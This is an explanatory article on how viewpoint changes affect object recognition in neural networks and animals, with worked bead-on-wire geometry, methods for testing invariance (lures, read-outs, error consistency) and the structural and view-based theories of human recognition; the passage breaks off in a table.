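# View-invariant and view-dependent object recognition in deep neural networks and animals

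## What a change of viewpoint does to an image

Visual object recognition is the ability to work out what an object is, or which object it is, from the light that reaches an eye or a camera. People and monkeys do it fast. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate that the processing behind a single glance takes under 200 milliseconds. They say the task is hard because an object almost never produces the same image twice. Its position in the visual field, its distance, the lighting and the viewing angle can all change.

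A view-invariant system recognises an object as well from new angles as from familiar ones, while a view-dependent system succeeds only near the angles it has already seen. Many neural networks trained on photographs have been view-dependent in tests that people, and even newborn chicks, pass. The geometry that makes new angles difficult is the same for a chick and a computer.

### Turning in the picture plane and turning in depth

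The viewpoint is the direction from which an eye or camera sees an object, measured as angles around the object. If 0 degrees is the front of a car, 90 degrees is its side.

Rotating a photograph of a car on a table top rotates the car in the picture plane. The distances between points in the image stay the same, and no part of the car appears or disappears. A car on a turntable rotates in depth. As a door turns away from the camera, it takes up less width in the image, which is called foreshortening. Near parts of the car also begin to hide far parts, which is called self-occlusion. Walking round the car has much the same result. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, describe how some surfaces come into view while others disappear, which changes the visible shape. They add that turning the object instead also moves it relative to the lights, which changes the shading and shadows.

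When the viewpoint changes, an object's outline can come from different points on its surface. Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, contrast a cube with an ellipsoid, a shape like an egg. The cube's outline comes from physical edges, and each edge stays the same edge for as long as it remains in sight. The ellipsoid has no edges, so its outline consists of the surface points that lie side-on to the viewer, which differ at every angle.

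### Three beads on a wire

A small example makes the cost of a turn exact. Take a wire that holds three beads, each at its own height. Every bead has a sideways position x and a depth z, and the viewer is far enough away that perspective plays no part. When the wire turns by an angle t about a vertical axis, each bead keeps its height, and its sideways position in the image becomes

x′ = x cos t + z sin t.

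Ullman and Basri use this formula for rotation about the vertical axis. This rotation doesn't change the points' heights, so three horizontal positions describe the whole image. Basri and Ullman's *Linear Operator for Object Recognition* likewise treats an image as a list of point positions.

The object to learn is a bent wire with beads at (x, z) = (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its image at 0 degrees, the training image, is (−1, 0, 1). The lure, which is the wrong object in a choice test, is a flat wire with beads at the same three heights, but its middle bead is at (0.3, 0). The table gives the squared distance of each image from the training image, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding positions.

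| Wire and angle | Image | Squared distance from training image |
|---|---|---|
| Bent wire, 10° | (−0.98, 0.17, 0.98) | 0.03 |
| Bent wire, 20° | (−0.94, 0.34, 0.94) | 0.12 |
| Bent wire, 60° | (−0.5, 0.87, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Flat wire, 0° | (−1, 0.3, 1) | 0.09 |

A system that picks whichever image is closest to the training image chooses correctly at 10 degrees, but from about 17 degrees on it chooses the flat wire. At 60 degrees, the training image's squared distance to the correct image is almost fourteen times its squared distance to the image of the flat wire. Part of the distance to the correct image comes from foreshortening, which has brought the outer beads from 2 units apart to 1. Most of it comes from the middle bead, which has moved 0.87 units sideways because it was at a different depth from the outer beads.

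In many tasks, one individual varies more in appearance as it turns or moves than two individuals differ from each other, according to *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015). LibreTexts' *Invariant Object Recognition in the What Pathway* likewise notes that raw visual similarity often conflicts with the grouping a learner needs.

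A better way of comparing images would not fully solve the problem, because one training image does not fully determine how the object looks from other viewpoints. If the middle bead of the bent wire were at depth 0 instead of depth 1, the image at 0 degrees would be the same, but at 60 degrees the bead would appear at 0 instead of 0.87. Similarly, Riesenhuber and Poggio observe in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition* that the frontal view of a new face does not contain enough information to predict its profile.

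When both wires are turned by 16.7 degrees, their images coincide at (−0.96, 0.29, 0.96). Because the wires share this view, any rule that assigns one value to all views of an object must assign both wires the same value. Moses and Ullman prove in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* that a chain of such shared views connects any object made of points to any other. A rule that assigns one value to all views of each possible object therefore assigns every object the same value and cannot distinguish them. The proof still holds if the rule fails on nearly 14% of viewing directions, provided that the directions where it fails are similar for similar objects.

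The proof covers only rules that must work for every possible object and that do not depend on which objects the system has learned. Moses and Ullman point out that rules for a narrower class of objects can avoid this limit. For mirror-symmetric objects, the ratios between the distances separating matching left and right points stay the same however the object is turned, so a rule can use them. *Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* derives further invariants for symmetric objects and for the corners of polyhedra, and says that readers had wrongly taken the general theorem to rule out all such cases. A system can also avoid the limit through experience with the particular object, since a few stored views can be combined to predict many others. In both cases the system needs knowledge that a single image of an arbitrary object does not supply.

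### What a neural network does with an image

An artificial neural network is a calculation built from simple units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer takes the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label, such as "car" or "ship".

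A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds in a labeled image, measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of images. No step explicitly involves depth or viewpoint, so the network acquires whatever tolerance of viewpoint helps lower the error on its training images.

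For any one image, the outputs of a layer form a list of numbers, which is the network's internal representation of the image at that layer. This list defines a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and DiCarlo and colleagues describe populations of neurons in the same way. As an object turns or moves, its point travels over a surface, and recognition is easy when a flat boundary can separate that surface from those of other objects. In the cells of the eye, the surfaces are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Later stages of the visual pathway flatten them and pull them apart. These stages rearrange the existing information, without adding any, until a weighted sum is enough to read it out.

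So the squared distances in the bead example, 1.25 and 0.09, are between images, and distances in a network's representation can be different. A good network would represent all views of the bent wire close together and the flat wire away from them. Experiments are needed to test whether training achieves this at angles missing from the training images.

### Why convolution helps with shifts and not with turns

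Most of the networks that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s contain convolutional layers. Each unit in such a layer receives input from only a small patch of the image. The layer applies the same set of weights, or filter, to every patch, a technique called weight sharing.

Take a row of six pixels, 0 1 2 0 0 0, and a filter that multiplies one pixel by 1 and its right-hand neighbour by 2 and adds the results. Sliding it along the row gives 2 5 2 0 0. Move the pattern two places to the right, so that the row reads 0 0 0 1 2 0, and the output is 0 0 2 5 2. The same numbers have moved two places. In symbols, if Φ is the layer, h the image and T a shift, then

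Φ(T h) = T Φ(h),

a property called translation equivariance. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses it to explain why convolutional detectors cope with positions that never occurred in training. If a later step keeps only the largest output, 5 in both rows, the position drops out altogether. Apart from effects at the picture's edges, then, a filter that has learned a pattern in one place has learned it everywhere.

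This works because a shift moves every point by the same amount, whatever the image shows. A rotation in the picture plane moves each point by an amount that depends on its position in the image, so a designer could add rotated copies of every filter, although ordinary convolutional layers have none. A rotation in depth by an angle t moves a point sideways by x(cos t − 1) + z sin t, where x is its horizontal position and z is its depth, which cannot be read from the image. When t is 60 degrees, the middle bead moves 0.87 units if its depth is 1 and does not move if its depth is 0, even though the starting image is the same in both cases. So no fixed rearrangement of pixels can turn every object by 60 degrees, and there is no set of weights to share across viewpoints.

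Leibo and colleagues tested the difference in simulation. Their model stored template images at many positions or angles and pooled the matches between those templates and a new image. For shifts, they used 100 faces and 100 patterns of random grey noise, moved by up to 40 pixels to either side. Noise templates let the model recognise faces wherever they appeared, and face templates worked just as well for noise. For rotation in depth, they used 40 faces, 20 cone-like objects and 20 objects built around a pyramid between two walls. The model beat a plain comparison of pixels only when the templates and test objects came from the same class. Tolerance of rotation in depth can therefore carry over to a new object as long as it has roughly the same three-dimensional shape as the old ones.

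Networks that learn their own filters have the same difficulty. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes networks trained to judge whether two images showed the same object. They learned the task for rotations in the picture plane from 1,024 training pairs, but none of the designs learned it for rotations in depth, even with twice as many pairs. These training sets are tiny, so the result is better evidence of what the architecture contributes without learning than of what a large network can learn.

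Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, briefly showed 89 people images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, and gave the same images to two convolutional networks. For both people and networks, rotation in depth was by far the hardest change, followed by size, rotation in the picture plane and position. This ranking may depend on how large a shift is compared with how large a turn. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, controlled for this by choosing shifts, size changes and tilts that altered the pixels by the same amount as turns in depth of 30 and 75 degrees. They recorded 127 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, a region that object recognition relies on. At the larger amount of change, the neurons kept their preferences better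 across size and position than across either kind of rotation, and a convolutional network showed the same order. Weight sharing explains the result for position but does not by itself explain why size was also easy.

### Which object, and what kind of object

"Recognition" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Tarr and Vuong give the example of deciding whether a distant shape is a bear, whether it is a grizzly, or whether it is the friendly Gentle Ben. DiCarlo and colleagues call the coarse task categorisation and the precise one identification. Logothetis and Sheinberg, in *Visual Object Recognition*, find a major distinction between the two in evidence from adults, infants, animals and people with brain damage. Tarr and Vuong also explain that the more readily a system treats different bears as the same, the worse it may be at telling them apart.

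A new viewpoint hurts identification more than categorization. Even the crude matching system could probably tell the turned wire with beads from a teacup, but it fails to identify which wire it is when the wire has turned 20 degrees. In the simulations by Leibo and colleagues, the model told cars from aeroplanes about equally well whichever group of objects had supplied its templates, but it did significantly better on individual faces with the face templates.

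Changes of viewpoint also affect the recognition of categories. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, trained a simple classifier to separate cars from aeroplanes. When they removed all differences of viewpoint, lighting, position and size from the images, one training picture of each class was enough for good performance. This suggests that much of the difficulty of the ordinary task comes from variation unrelated to whether the image shows a car or an aeroplane.

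A model can therefore score high on category labels and still recognize individuals poorly. Machine-learning researchers now test the recognition of individuals separately and call it instance-level recognition. *IIR-VLM* (2026) tests it on objects, people, faces and pets, with wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 89.8% on the objects.

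Newer networks also struggle with changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) cites recent studies in which leading vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others, failed catastrophically on objects at unusual angles. Geometry alone cannot explain these failures, because people face the same geometry. It is therefore important to ask why networks fail at new views after training on millions of images, and which kinds of training reduce the failure. Measuring the failure is also difficult, because the choice of distractor, angle and label can make the same system look good or bad.

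## Invariance, tolerance and view dependence, and how each is tested

Researchers use "invariant" to describe an animal's choices, the firing of its brain cells and the layers of a network. One of these can be invariant when another is not. For example, a monkey may correctly pick out an object from every side even though no single cell in its brain responds the same way to every side. Each is also tested differently, and some of the tests are easy to pass without recognising the object's shape.

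### The definitions

Let x be an object in some position relative to the viewer, T a turn of that object in depth, and f whatever the system computes from the image, such as a choice, a firing rate or the list of numbers in one layer. T acts on the object because no fixed operation on pixels can turn every object. The system is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so the output stays the same after the turn. The system is equivariant if

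f(Tx) = R(T) f(x),

where R(T) is a rule that depends on the turn but not on the object. Someone who names a mug gives the same answer whichever way the mug faces. Someone who points in the direction of its handle gives an answer that turns with the mug. Invariance is the special case in which R(T) changes nothing.

A system that gives the same output to everything satisfies the first equation, so invariance is useful only if the system also tells objects apart. A system that is equivariant for every possible object must also give some different images the same output. The bent wire with its middle bead at depth 1 has the same image at 0 degrees as the wire with that bead at depth 0, so f gives them the same output there. Since R(T) does not depend on the object, their outputs at 60 degrees must match too, although their images now differ. Real systems can therefore have either property only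 approximately or only for certain objects.

For recognition, the useful measure is how accuracy changes with the angle between a new view and the nearest familiar one. Suppose a system gets 90% right on familiar views in a task where guessing gives 50%. If it still gets 90% right on views 60 degrees away, its recognition is view-invariant over that range. If accuracy falls to 75%, recognition is view-tolerant, and if it falls to 50%, recognition is view-dependent. Each label holds only for the angles, objects and lures tested.

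Invariance means that accuracy is the same at two views, which a small experiment cannot establish. With 100 trials at each view, a fall from 85% to 75% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small experiments therefore tend to make recognition look invariant.

### Single units, populations and behaviour

A hypothetical layer with three units shows how the levels can differ. The layer responds to two objects, A and B, with outputs s + 2 cos θ, cos θ and sin θ, where s is 1 for A and −1 for B, and θ is the viewpoint.

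| Viewpoint | Outputs for object A | Outputs for object B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 90° | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 180° | (−1, −1, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) |

No unit is invariant. Unit 1 responds more strongly to A than to B at every viewpoint, but its output for A at 180 degrees is lower than its output for B at 0 degrees, so unit 1 alone cannot identify the object. A weighted sum of the units can identify it, because unit 1 minus twice unit 2 equals 1 for A and −1 for B at every angle. A choice based on that sum is therefore view-invariant. The layer as a whole is equivariant, because the standard formulas for cos(θ + t) and sin(θ + t) convert its outputs at angle θ into its outputs at θ + t in the same way for both objects.

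DiCarlo and colleagues argue that a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex need not respond equally strongly to all views of an object, as long as it keeps its order of preference among objects over some range of views. They call this neuronal tolerance, a narrower sense of "tolerance" than in "view-tolerant recognition".

Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, tested the idea for shifts in position and for the presence of other objects. They recorded 68 cells in two monkeys that looked at a star, a triangle and a cross in three positions, alone or together. Simple weighted sums of the cells' responses were enough to identify which shapes were present. The team then simulated many kinds of population and found that recognition depended on each cell keeping the same order of preference among shapes. Response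 strength did not need to stay constant, and constancy could do harm, because a population that responds identically at every position carries no information about where each object is. The experiment did not test rotation in depth, so the argument extends to viewpoint only by analogy.

Measured tolerance to turning an object also differs between single cells and populations of cells. *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* reports earlier work in which single cells tolerated changes of 30 to 60 degrees and populations up to 90 degrees. The 90-degree figure comes from monkeys that had learned to associate different views of the same object, so part of the gap may reflect training. Ratan Murty and Arun found that tolerance of rotation and of new views arose later in the neurons' response than tolerance of size and position, so a recording that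 stops early will underestimate tolerance of rotation and of new views.

### Keeping the viewpoint and still recognising the object

The invented layer recognises A and B while keeping the viewpoint in units 2 and 3. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call one version of this strategy factorization. A system factorizes viewpoint and identity when turning an object and replacing it with another change the activity along different directions. They measure factorization as the share of the variation due to one factor that lies outside the directions along which the other factors change the activity.

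In the invented layer, changing the object changes only unit 1. Over a full circle of viewpoints, the variance is 2 in unit 1 and 0.5 in each of the other units, so one third of the variation due to viewpoint lies outside the identity direction. If unit 1 were simply s, all of that variation would lie outside the identity direction. Both versions contain the same information, but the second is easier to use because a rule learned from a single view ("unit 1 is positive") would work at all views.

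Lindsey and Issa tested the importance of this arrangement in recordings from monkeys. The data came from 128 recording sites in inferior temporal cortex and 128 in V4, an earlier area. In the images, the object varied independently of its pose and background. They rotated the data mathematically so that differences between objects lay more along the directions in which images of the same object already varied. This left the measured invariance unchanged but sharply reduced how well a simple decoder could identify the object, so invariance alone did not account for the decoder's success.

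They also tested many neural networks on 4,000 images that varied the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the lighting or the background, one at a time. Trained networks had more factorized codes for all four than an untrained network did. Training usually raised invariance to lighting and background but lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. A network can therefore get better at recognising objects while its internal code becomes more sensitive to pose and viewpoint, so measuring how much the code changes when an object turns is a poor substitute for testing recognition.

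### Testing on views held back from training

The most direct test is to train a system on some viewpoints and test it on others. If the training views are at 0 and 60 degrees about the vertical axis, a test at 30 degrees measures interpolation and a test at 90 degrees measures extrapolation. A third test tilts the object towards the viewer, which can reveal its top, as rotation about the vertical axis cannot. Interpolation is the easiest of the three because the training views on either side usually show most of the surfaces visible in between.

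A test can become training if the subject learns from its successes. Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009), in *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, guarded against this when testing rats. They used 40 new combinations of size and angle for each object, gave no feedback on some of them, and separately analysed the first showing of each. These combinations lay within the range of angles the rats had already seen, but a later stage turned the objects about a new axis. The team also criticised an earlier experiment in which rats could earn rewards by using only the brightness of the lower half of the screen.

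A coloured patch can mislead in the same way. Suppose one object has a red patch that is visible at every test angle, and the other has none. A system that only detects red will score perfectly at all of those angles. Its behaviour is invariant, but it will fail once the patch turns out of sight or the lure has a patch too. Painting both objects the same grey removes this cue, but a system can still rely on a distinctive corner. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) accept that their chicks and networks may have relied on features smaller than the whole object. They also point out that success at new angles does not imply a three-dimensional model of the object.

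Symmetry causes a different problem, because the angle between two views can greatly overstate the difference between the images. If the outer beads of the bent wire hung at the same height, the wire would be mirror-symmetric and its image at −60 degrees would be an exact left-right flip of its image at 60 degrees. A system trained at 60 degrees could then recognize the wire at −60 degrees, a turn of 120 degrees, just by treating mirror images as the same. Many image networks learn to do this because their training often includes randomly flipped pictures. A plain ball looks the same from every angle, so even a view-dependent system would pass the test. For this reason, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, left out objects that do not look distinct at different angles.

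### Choosing against a lure

In a two-way choice, the subject sees either the right object and a lure, or one picture with two possible names. Chance is fixed at 50%, and there is little room for a bias towards any one answer. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the lure. If the target is the bent wire, a teacup is an easy lure and the flat wire is a hard one.

A useful standard is therefore to use test views in which the lure's image is closer to the training image than the correct object's image is. Pandey and colleagues report that newborn chicks still chose well in such cases, which rules out a simple comparison of pixels but not one based on colour or a single feature.

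Lures can also be unfair to one kind of subject. Ollikka and colleagues showed people and networks 147 pictures of 51 kinds of object and offered two names for each picture. The wrong name was the mistaken answer of an image classifier, EfficientNet, if it had misidentified the turned object, and usually its second choice otherwise. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but five other networks still averaged 80.0% on the turned objects it had recognised and 54.2% on those it had missed. People showed no significant difference between the two sets. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also reported the two sets separately.

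Offering a choice of names can help people more than image classifiers. A person who did not recognize a rotated stretcher may reconsider after seeing the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick", but a classifier cannot, because the experimenters only compare the scores it has already assigned to the two labels.

### Finding the odd one out

An odd-one-out trial shows one object from two viewpoints, A and A′, together with a different object, B. The subject has to pick B but doesn't need to name the objects. Chance accuracy is one third. The experimenter can make a trial harder by widening the angle between A and A′ or by making B more similar to A.

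The wires show why the task is hard. Let A be the bent wire at 0 degrees, A′ the same wire at 60 degrees and B the flat wire at 0 degrees. The squared distance between the images is 1.25 for A and A′, 0.09 for A and B, and 0.82 for A′ and B. A system that rejects the image least like the other two therefore rejects A′ instead of B, the image of the different wire.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, use this design and show each participant an object in only one trial, so that nobody can learn the objects during the test. They also read the models' choices without training a decoder on the task. Differences in surface colour or lighting can still reveal the answer. A model can also fail because the experimenter's rule for converting its internal activity into a choice misses information that another rule would capture.

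### Watching what an animal prefers

Newborn animals cannot follow instructions, but researchers can test what they recognize by watching what they approach. In the chick experiment, each bird first lived with one object. Later, that object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall, and a trial counted as correct if the bird spent more time with the familiar object. The birds received no reward for choosing correctly, so the test measured what they had learned from looking.

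A chick might prefer the shape of one object, so half the birds grew up with each object. This cancels the preference in the group average, though not in an individual bird. A failure is harder to interpret, because an animal may tell two objects apart but prefer neither. The unfamiliar object also becomes more familiar over repeated trials.

### What a linear read-out adds

Many networks learn without labels and output only a list of numbers, so they have no behaviour to observe. Experimenters usually solve this by adding a linear read-out, which multiplies the output of each unit in one layer by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training changes only the read-out's weights and threshold, while the network itself stays frozen.

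The result depends heavily on which views are used to train the read-out. In the invented layer, a read-out trained only at 0 degrees receives (3, 1, 0) for A and (1, 1, 0) for B. The natural rule is that the object is A if unit 1 exceeds 2. Beyond 60 degrees, unit 1 falls below 2 even for A, so the read-out calls everything B and scores 50%. A read-out trained at both 0 and 180 degrees learns that the object is A if unit 1 minus twice unit 2 is positive, which works at every angle. The same layer therefore seems view-dependent when the read-out is trained on one view and perfectly invariant when it is trained on two.

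Pandey and colleagues compared both kinds of training on networks that had learned from a simulation of the chicks' surroundings. When they trained the read-out on labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the twelfth, the five learning methods in their first experiment scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. When they trained it on one range and tested it on the other 11, scores were lower but still above chance. The second test is the fairer comparison, since each chick had seen only one range. Even then, the read-out had labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and saw the second object only during testing.

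Untrained networks are a necessary baseline. With the generous read-out, a convolutional network with random weights scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34, so a score in the seventies may owe little to what the network learned. Accuracy on the images used to train the read-out is not evidence of invariance, because a linear read-out from 512 units, the size of the layer in these networks, can almost always separate up to 513 images under any labelling.

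Li and colleagues describe the output of a linear read-out as a measure of explicit information, meaning what a weighted sum can extract, rather than of all the information present. When a linear read-out fails to identify an object, a more complex decoder might still recover the object's identity from the same layer. A successful read-out does not show that the network uses the information.

Pandey and colleagues also tried an alternative that needs no labels. They attached a second network to the frozen one, trained it to reconstruct images of the single object in the simulated chamber, and compared its reconstruction errors for the familiar and the unfamiliar object. The average error was lower for the familiar object with a convolutional network and with three of four vision transformers. This test is closer to the chicks' situation, but a difference in average error does not give the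 share of correct choices, so it is hard to compare with the chicks' scores.

### Putting scores on one scale

An accuracy of 70% means less when guessing gives 50% than when guessing gives 33%. The usual correction sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Bonnen and colleagues compare results from different kinds of trial by rescaling accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 in a two-way choice and 0.55 in a three-item odd-one-out task. The scale corrects for the number of options but not for the difficulty of the lures.

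Animals of the same species also differ from one another, which limits how closely any model can be expected to match them. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, Pandey and colleagues correlated each chick's accuracy across the 12 viewpoint ranges with the group's average. This gives an upper bound, which is slightly too high because each chick contributes to the average. Correlating each chick with the average of the other chicks gives a lower bound. A model whose correlation with the average chick falls between the bounds agrees with the group about as well as a typical chick does.

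The word "ceiling" is misleading here because a model that followed the average pattern with less random variation than a single bird would score above the upper bound. The correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of performance, so a model that was 20 points worse than the chicks at every viewpoint could still have a perfect correlation.

Pandey and colleagues call the chicks' recognition view-invariant because it succeeded at new angles, but on the strict definition the same data look more like tolerance. When they split the chicks at random into two groups, the groups' patterns of performance across viewpoints correlated at 0.84 on average, after a correction for the smaller size of each half. Some viewpoints were therefore reliably harder than others.

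### Comparing errors image by image

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to detect this. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Two systems with accuracies p and q that make their errors independently would agree by chance on a share of

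expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa, is then

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means that the two systems agree only as often as expected by chance, 1 means that they err on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that they agree less often than expected by chance.

If a person recognises 70% of a set of turned objects and a network recognises 67%, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.568 of the images if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 0.60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.07, so their agreement is only slightly above chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have copied from the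 other, with the rest given independently.

Kappa is a noisy measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, so a kappa of 0.07 from an experiment of that size could reflect only chance agreement. They conclude that the gap between people and networks is probably real but that many reported differences between networks are not statistically significant.

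Kappa also has a maximum that depends on the two accuracies. If a person gets 99% right and a network 67%, the expected agreement is 0.667. The highest possible agreement is 0.68, reached when the network fails on every image that the person misses, so kappa cannot exceed 0.04. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is always 0. This affects viewpoint research because people with unlimited time make very few errors on rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues calculated kappa from people who saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds and made enough errors to compare. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, since kappa then reflects copied answers whatever the accuracy of the network.

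Even a high kappa would not prove that two systems recognise objects in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

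## Stored views and structural descriptions in human recognition

People easily recognise most everyday objects from new angles, yet they can fail to recognise an unfamiliar shape that has turned by 40 degrees. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists developed two theories to explain this. In the structural theory, people identify an object's parts and how they fit together, and this description stays the same over a wide range of angles. In the view-based theory, people store several views of an object and combine them to recognise it from other angles. The theories make different predictions about which new views will be hard to recognise.

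### Parts and their relations

David Marr and Keith Nishihara gave the structural theory an influential early form in 1978. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes the stages Marr proposed. Early vision finds edges and corners, then works out how the visible surfaces lie relative to the viewer. The brain then builds a description of the object itself, which locates each part relative to the object's own main axes. This description does not depend on the viewpoint, but the steps leading to it do. Recognition should therefore fail when an elongated object is seen end-on, because its long axis is hidden. According to *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994), nobody had managed to program the full reconstruction, though many psychologists accepted the idea.

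Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed a way to find an object's parts without reconstructing the whole object. It starts from a line drawing of the object's edges and checks whether they are straight, curved, symmetrical or parallel, and whether they end at a common point. Biederman calls these five properties nonaccidental. A straight edge projects to a straight line from every angle, while a curved edge looks straight only from the rare angle at which the curve lies edge-on to the viewer. A straight line in the image is therefore good evidence of a straight edge in the world. Lengths and angles are much less reliable. Turning the bent wire by 60 degrees, for example, halved the distance between its outer beads in the image.

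The viewer then divides the object where its outline bends sharply inwards and matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, which Biederman calls geons. Each geon is the shape that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges and one of three degrees of symmetry, and it can stay the same size, grow, or grow and then shrink. The axis can be straight or curved, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. A brick, for example, shows three parallel edges and an inner corner where three edges meet, while a cylinder shows two parallel edges and no such corner. The viewer can see these differences in the flat image, so they don't need to build a three-dimensional model of each part.

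The same geons can form different objects. A cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it goes across the top. Memory therefore holds a structural description, which lists the geons, their relative sizes, their orientations and where they join. Biederman compares geons to the roughly 44 speech sounds that make up all English words, and argues that two or three geons are usually enough for quick recognition.

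Biederman limited the theory to the first, fast categorisation of single objects with definite boundaries, such as chairs and giraffes. It does not cover water or sand, and it gives colour and texture a secondary role. In *Dynamic Binding*, Hummel and Biederman (1990) turned the theory into a neural network that takes an object's edges as input. A later version of that network still worked only on simplified line drawings.

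In 1993 Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein set out three conditions under which recognition should not depend on viewpoint:

- The object divides into geons.
- The objects that a person must tell apart have different structural descriptions.
- Both views show the same geons in the same relations.

The last condition allows for some view dependence. If a mug turns until its handle is hidden, its description changes, so the viewer needs to store more than one description of the mug. Performance should then drop abruptly when a part disappears, rather than gradually as the object rotates. Bent wires fail the second condition because they all consist of similar straight segments joined end to end and differ only in lengths and angles.

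### Storing several views

Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker argued in 1989 that people store several views of each object and convert a new view to the nearest stored one. Earlier work had found that people who practise with an object at many angles end up recognising it about equally well at all of them, which could mean that they formed one invariant description or that they stored every practised view. Tarr and Pinker's experiments, which Bülthoff and colleagues describe, addressed this ambiguity.

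Tarr and Pinker taught people to name three or four new objects from a single viewpoint. The objects had similar parts in different arrangements, so no single part was enough to identify an object. People then practised naming them from a small set of other viewpoints until performance was nearly equal at all viewpoints. Finally, Tarr and Pinker showed the objects from new angles. Errors and naming times rose with the distance from the nearest practised view, about as steeply as they had at the start of practice. If people had learned a view-invariant description of each object, they should have done as well at the new angles as at the practised ones.

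That result implies that people store views, but it does not explain how they get from a stored view to a new one. Shimon Ullman and Ronen Basri supplied one answer with linear combinations. At 0 degrees the sideways positions of the three beads on the bent wire are (−1, 0, 1), and at 60 degrees they are (−0.5, 0.87, 0.5). The view at 30 degrees follows from these two lists alone:

0.577 × (−1, 0, 1) + 0.577 × (−0.5, 0.87, 0.5) = (−0.87, 0.5, 0.87).

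For any angle t, the weight on the 0-degree view is sin(60° − t) / sin 60° and the weight on the 60-degree view is sin t / sin 60°. The same two weights work for every bead, so the viewer doesn't need to calculate depth. The formulas also work outside the trained range. At 90 degrees the weights are −0.577 and 1.155, and they give the exact answer, (0, 1, 0).

The calculation assumes that the viewer knows which beads match between the two views, that no bead is hidden behind another part, and that the wire turns only about the vertical axis. It also needs points that stay fixed on the object, which an egg's smooth outline lacks. Tilting the wire towards the viewer changes the beads' heights. Both stored views contain the same heights, so combining those heights cannot give the new ones. A version of the method that combines sideways positions with heights can handle the tilt, because the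 sideways positions together imply the depths. In the example, the list (0, 1, 0) is also the list of the beads' depths.

Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman proposed a different mechanism in 1990. Each stored view has a unit that responds most strongly to that view and less and less to images further from it. A weighted sum of these responses decides whether the object is present. With a bell-shaped response, the sum is

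f(x) = c₁ exp(−‖x − v₁‖² / 2σ²) + … + cₙ exp(−‖x − vₙ‖² / 2σ²).

Here x is the list of positions in the new image, v₁ to vₙ are the stored views, c₁ to cₙ are weights, and σ sets how quickly each response fades. The double bars stand for distance, so the formula uses the same squared distances as the bead example. In this method, called view interpolation, the system recognises the object when f(x) exceeds a threshold.

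The table shows both methods applied to the bent wire, with stored views at 0 and 60 degrees. For the tuned units, both weights are 1 and σ is 0.5. The weights a and b in the linear combination satisfy a² + ab + b² = 1 whenever the image shows the wire after a pure rotation about the vertical axis.

| Image | Linear combination: a, b | a² + ab + b² | Sum of tuned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent wire, 30° | 0.577, 0.577 | 1 | 1.01 |
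| Bent wire, 90° | −0.577, 1.155 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Bent wire, 120° | −1, 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
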